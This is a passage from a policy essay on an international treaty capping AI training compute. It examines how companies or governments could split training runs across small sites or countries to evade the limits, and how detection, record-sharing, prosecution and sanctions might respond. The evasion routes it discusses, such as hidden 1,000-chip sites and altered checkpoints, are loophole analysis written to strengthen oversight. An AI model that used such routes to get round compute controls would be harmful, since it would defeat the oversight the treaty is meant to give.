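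No article of the treaty expressly requires separate training runs to be added together. The treaty defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, so a developer could argue that a resumed run is a new one. This may not matter for large runs, because the developer must hand over the training code with each report. Inspectors could refuse to approve a second run if they saw that it started from the first one's checkpoint. But runs below 10²² FLOP need no report. A developer could use a series of them to take an older public model past the post-training limit, and each would be lawful on a literal reading. Adding the word "cumulative" to the limits would fix this.

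Members must prohibit training above the limits and must not permit anyone in their jurisdiction to do it, but the treaty expressly requires laws with deterrent penalties only for restricted research. That research includes training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the compute thresholds. A member must therefore penalize a researcher who invents such a method, but the treaty does not specify what penalty, if any, applies to a company that uses it. In practice a member could hardly enforce the training ban without penalties, but one might choose prison and another a small fine.

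The article on research does address work split among countries. It bars members from assisting prohibited research, including by funding it, hosting it or supplying chips for it. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three countries would have to stop the part that takes place on its territory. A treaty clause on training could use the same approach.

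### Doubts about dispersed training

Barnett (2026), one of the treaty's drafters, has since described how it could fail. *The Closing Window* treats distributed training as one of the main ways to build a dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters, and Barnett expects the problem to be hard to reverse once the techniques exist.

One response Barnett considers is for governments to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which the treaty already caps at 1,280 gigabytes. Ordinary training needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a site at that cap could hold a model of about 80 billion weights, slightly larger than Covenant-72B. The 500-billion-weight model in the earlier examples would need about 8,000 gigabytes. However, participants can divide the model itself among sites, as the Pluralis project did, although this usually requires more frequent communication.

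Governments could also lower the 16-chip limit, which would make monitoring more intrusive, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Barnett thinks competent adversaries might evade detection by the providers and suggests intelligence agencies as another option.

Small sites are hard to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that splits 100,000 H100s across 20 data centers, with 5,000 at each. If developers can pool sites like these, inspectors must monitor all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. They compared eight treaty proposals and concluded that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as violations require less compute.

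Paper records can help a government learn who owns AI chips, and so whom to ask about them, even if it doesn't know where the chips are. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But it has located facilities holding only 15 percent of the chips, partly because it looked only for large sites.

### What drug and organized crime treaties achieved

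Countries have often agreed to criminalize the same conduct. The 1988 Vienna convention on drug trafficking requires its members to criminalize trafficking, cooperate in investigating it and confiscate the proceeds, according to LegaCarta's *United Nations Convention against the Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs*. The United Nations' Palermo convention on organized crime (2000) requires its members to criminalize participation in an organized criminal group, money laundering, corruption and obstruction of justice.

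These treaties set a minimum but did not make national laws uniform. The Palermo convention lets each country describe the offenses and their defenses in its own law, and choose between two definitions of participating in a criminal group. Countries must hold companies liable, but the liability may be criminal, civil or administrative. National laws vary even more under the Vienna convention. Singapore can execute drug traffickers, while Canada and Uruguay have legalized the sale of cannabis and remain members.

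The minimum is still useful because it leads countries to criminalize the same conduct, which extradition requires. An AI treaty could likewise oblige members to criminalize splitting a model's training to evade the common limit, with a maximum prison sentence of at least a set length. It could also copy Palermo's rule that courts may infer purpose from "objective factual circumstances". Members would still differ on proof, since some might put part of the burden on the defendant, as Australia does in cash-structuring cases.

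The Palermo convention might cover some AI cases without a new treaty. It applies to any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, if the crime crosses borders and involves three or more people acting together over time for material gain. If country A's structuring offense carried a maximum sentence of five years, the convention might cover the managers of the three subsidiaries. But country B would still have no such offense, and the convention wouldn't require it to create one.

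*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law already requires states to regulate dangerous AI with laws that deter effectively. If that's right, a country that ignored the danger would be in breach. But each state can choose how to meet this duty, so the duty wouldn't require states to adopt the same compute threshold or create matching crimes.

### What an AI treaty would have to add

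The duty to criminalize evasion depends on a common method of counting training compute. Members would have to add up all the compute that goes into one model's weights, wherever the training took place, and agree on how to treat synthetic data, merged models and number formats. If B kept its own counting rule, its courts could find that the three subsidiaries had not evaded the threshold.

Members would also need jurisdiction over their own companies and citizens abroad. International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and, under the nationality principle, what its nationals do elsewhere. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18 percent of them, which accounted for 48 percent of the total investment. A US law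 could therefore reach a lot of foreign computing through the operators. The figures are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for over half the projects.

Britain has been extending companies' criminal liability for fraud, bribery and tax evasion beyond its borders, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). A treaty could require members to extend liability in the same way to a parent company that directs a split training run from one country and does the computing in others. Otherwise the parent could move its planning staff to country C.

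Jurisdiction over a company doesn't let a country's investigators search a data center in another country. They normally have to ask the other government for help, which can take months, while a large training run may last only ten weeks. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China have laws compelling their companies to hand over data wherever they store it, but the host country may object, and a legal claim to the data doesn't guarantee control over it.

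A treaty could instead require members to exchange cloud records routinely. Sharing records among providers is already hard within one country, so governments might exchange only each large customer's identity, owner and total compute. Ansari points out that the EU, US and UK approaches have all relied on developers' own compute figures, without an independent way to check them. If each country passed those figures on, the others would learn only what the developer chose to report.

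Governments could also exchange a short code calculated from each checkpoint file, which would let them compare checkpoints without revealing the model. If the last checkpoint in B and the first one in C had the same code, the two runs would clearly belong together. A developer could prevent a match by changing a single weight, so a mismatch would not show that the runs were separate.

The treaty would also need a rule on which country prosecutes. Without one, A, B and C might all charge the same managers, or each might wait for the others to pay for a long trial. The country where the managers planned the split seems the best default, because the messages that prove their purpose are probably there. If a suspect is elsewhere, the country holding the suspect should have to extradite or prosecute. The Palermo convention also provides for transferring cases between countries.

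A government might put a favored company through a token trial to protect it from a real one abroad. The statute of the International Criminal Court allows a second trial if the first was meant to shield the accused, and an AI treaty could make the same exception.

### When a government is behind the split

A government may tolerate splitting because it wants its companies to catch up with foreign rivals, or it may direct the training itself. Other countries then can't achieve much by prosecuting individuals, because the government won't extradite engineers who followed its orders, and its officials may have immunity in foreign courts. In 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none is known to have stood trial.

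A government also has less reason than a company to split a run among legal entities, since it controls the regulator. It would instead divide the chips among buildings to hide them from other countries. One building might be enough for a 10²⁴ FLOP model, because by Scher and colleagues' figures 1,000 hidden H100s could train it in under 12 days. A 10²⁶ FLOP model would take the same site more than three years, but 20 such sites working together at full efficiency could train it in about two months. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence agencies could find 1,000-chip sites.

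Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips before a ban, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centers. The START treaties offer some precedent for overcoming such distrust, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites. Barnett doubts that leaders today would accept equivalent inspections for AI.

A member that tolerates illegal training violates the treaty. Another member can demand an explanation, due within five days, or request an inspection, for which the suspected country must grant access within 24 hours. But inspections need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first two members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection on its own territory, and probably also a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. Both countries would still have their own intelligence agencies, and the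 treaty protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum.

If a government refuses to stop, other members can impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the treaty allows them to sabotage or seize the chips, or destroy them by military force. They need credible evidence that the activity is aimed at superintelligence. However, the treaty presumes that aim whenever someone exceeds the training limits without authorization, so nobody has to prove why a government divided the work. That presumption is a reasonable basis for demanding an inspection but a much weaker one for an air strike, particularly if the case depends on adding up compute estimates for 20 buildings that inspectors have never entered.
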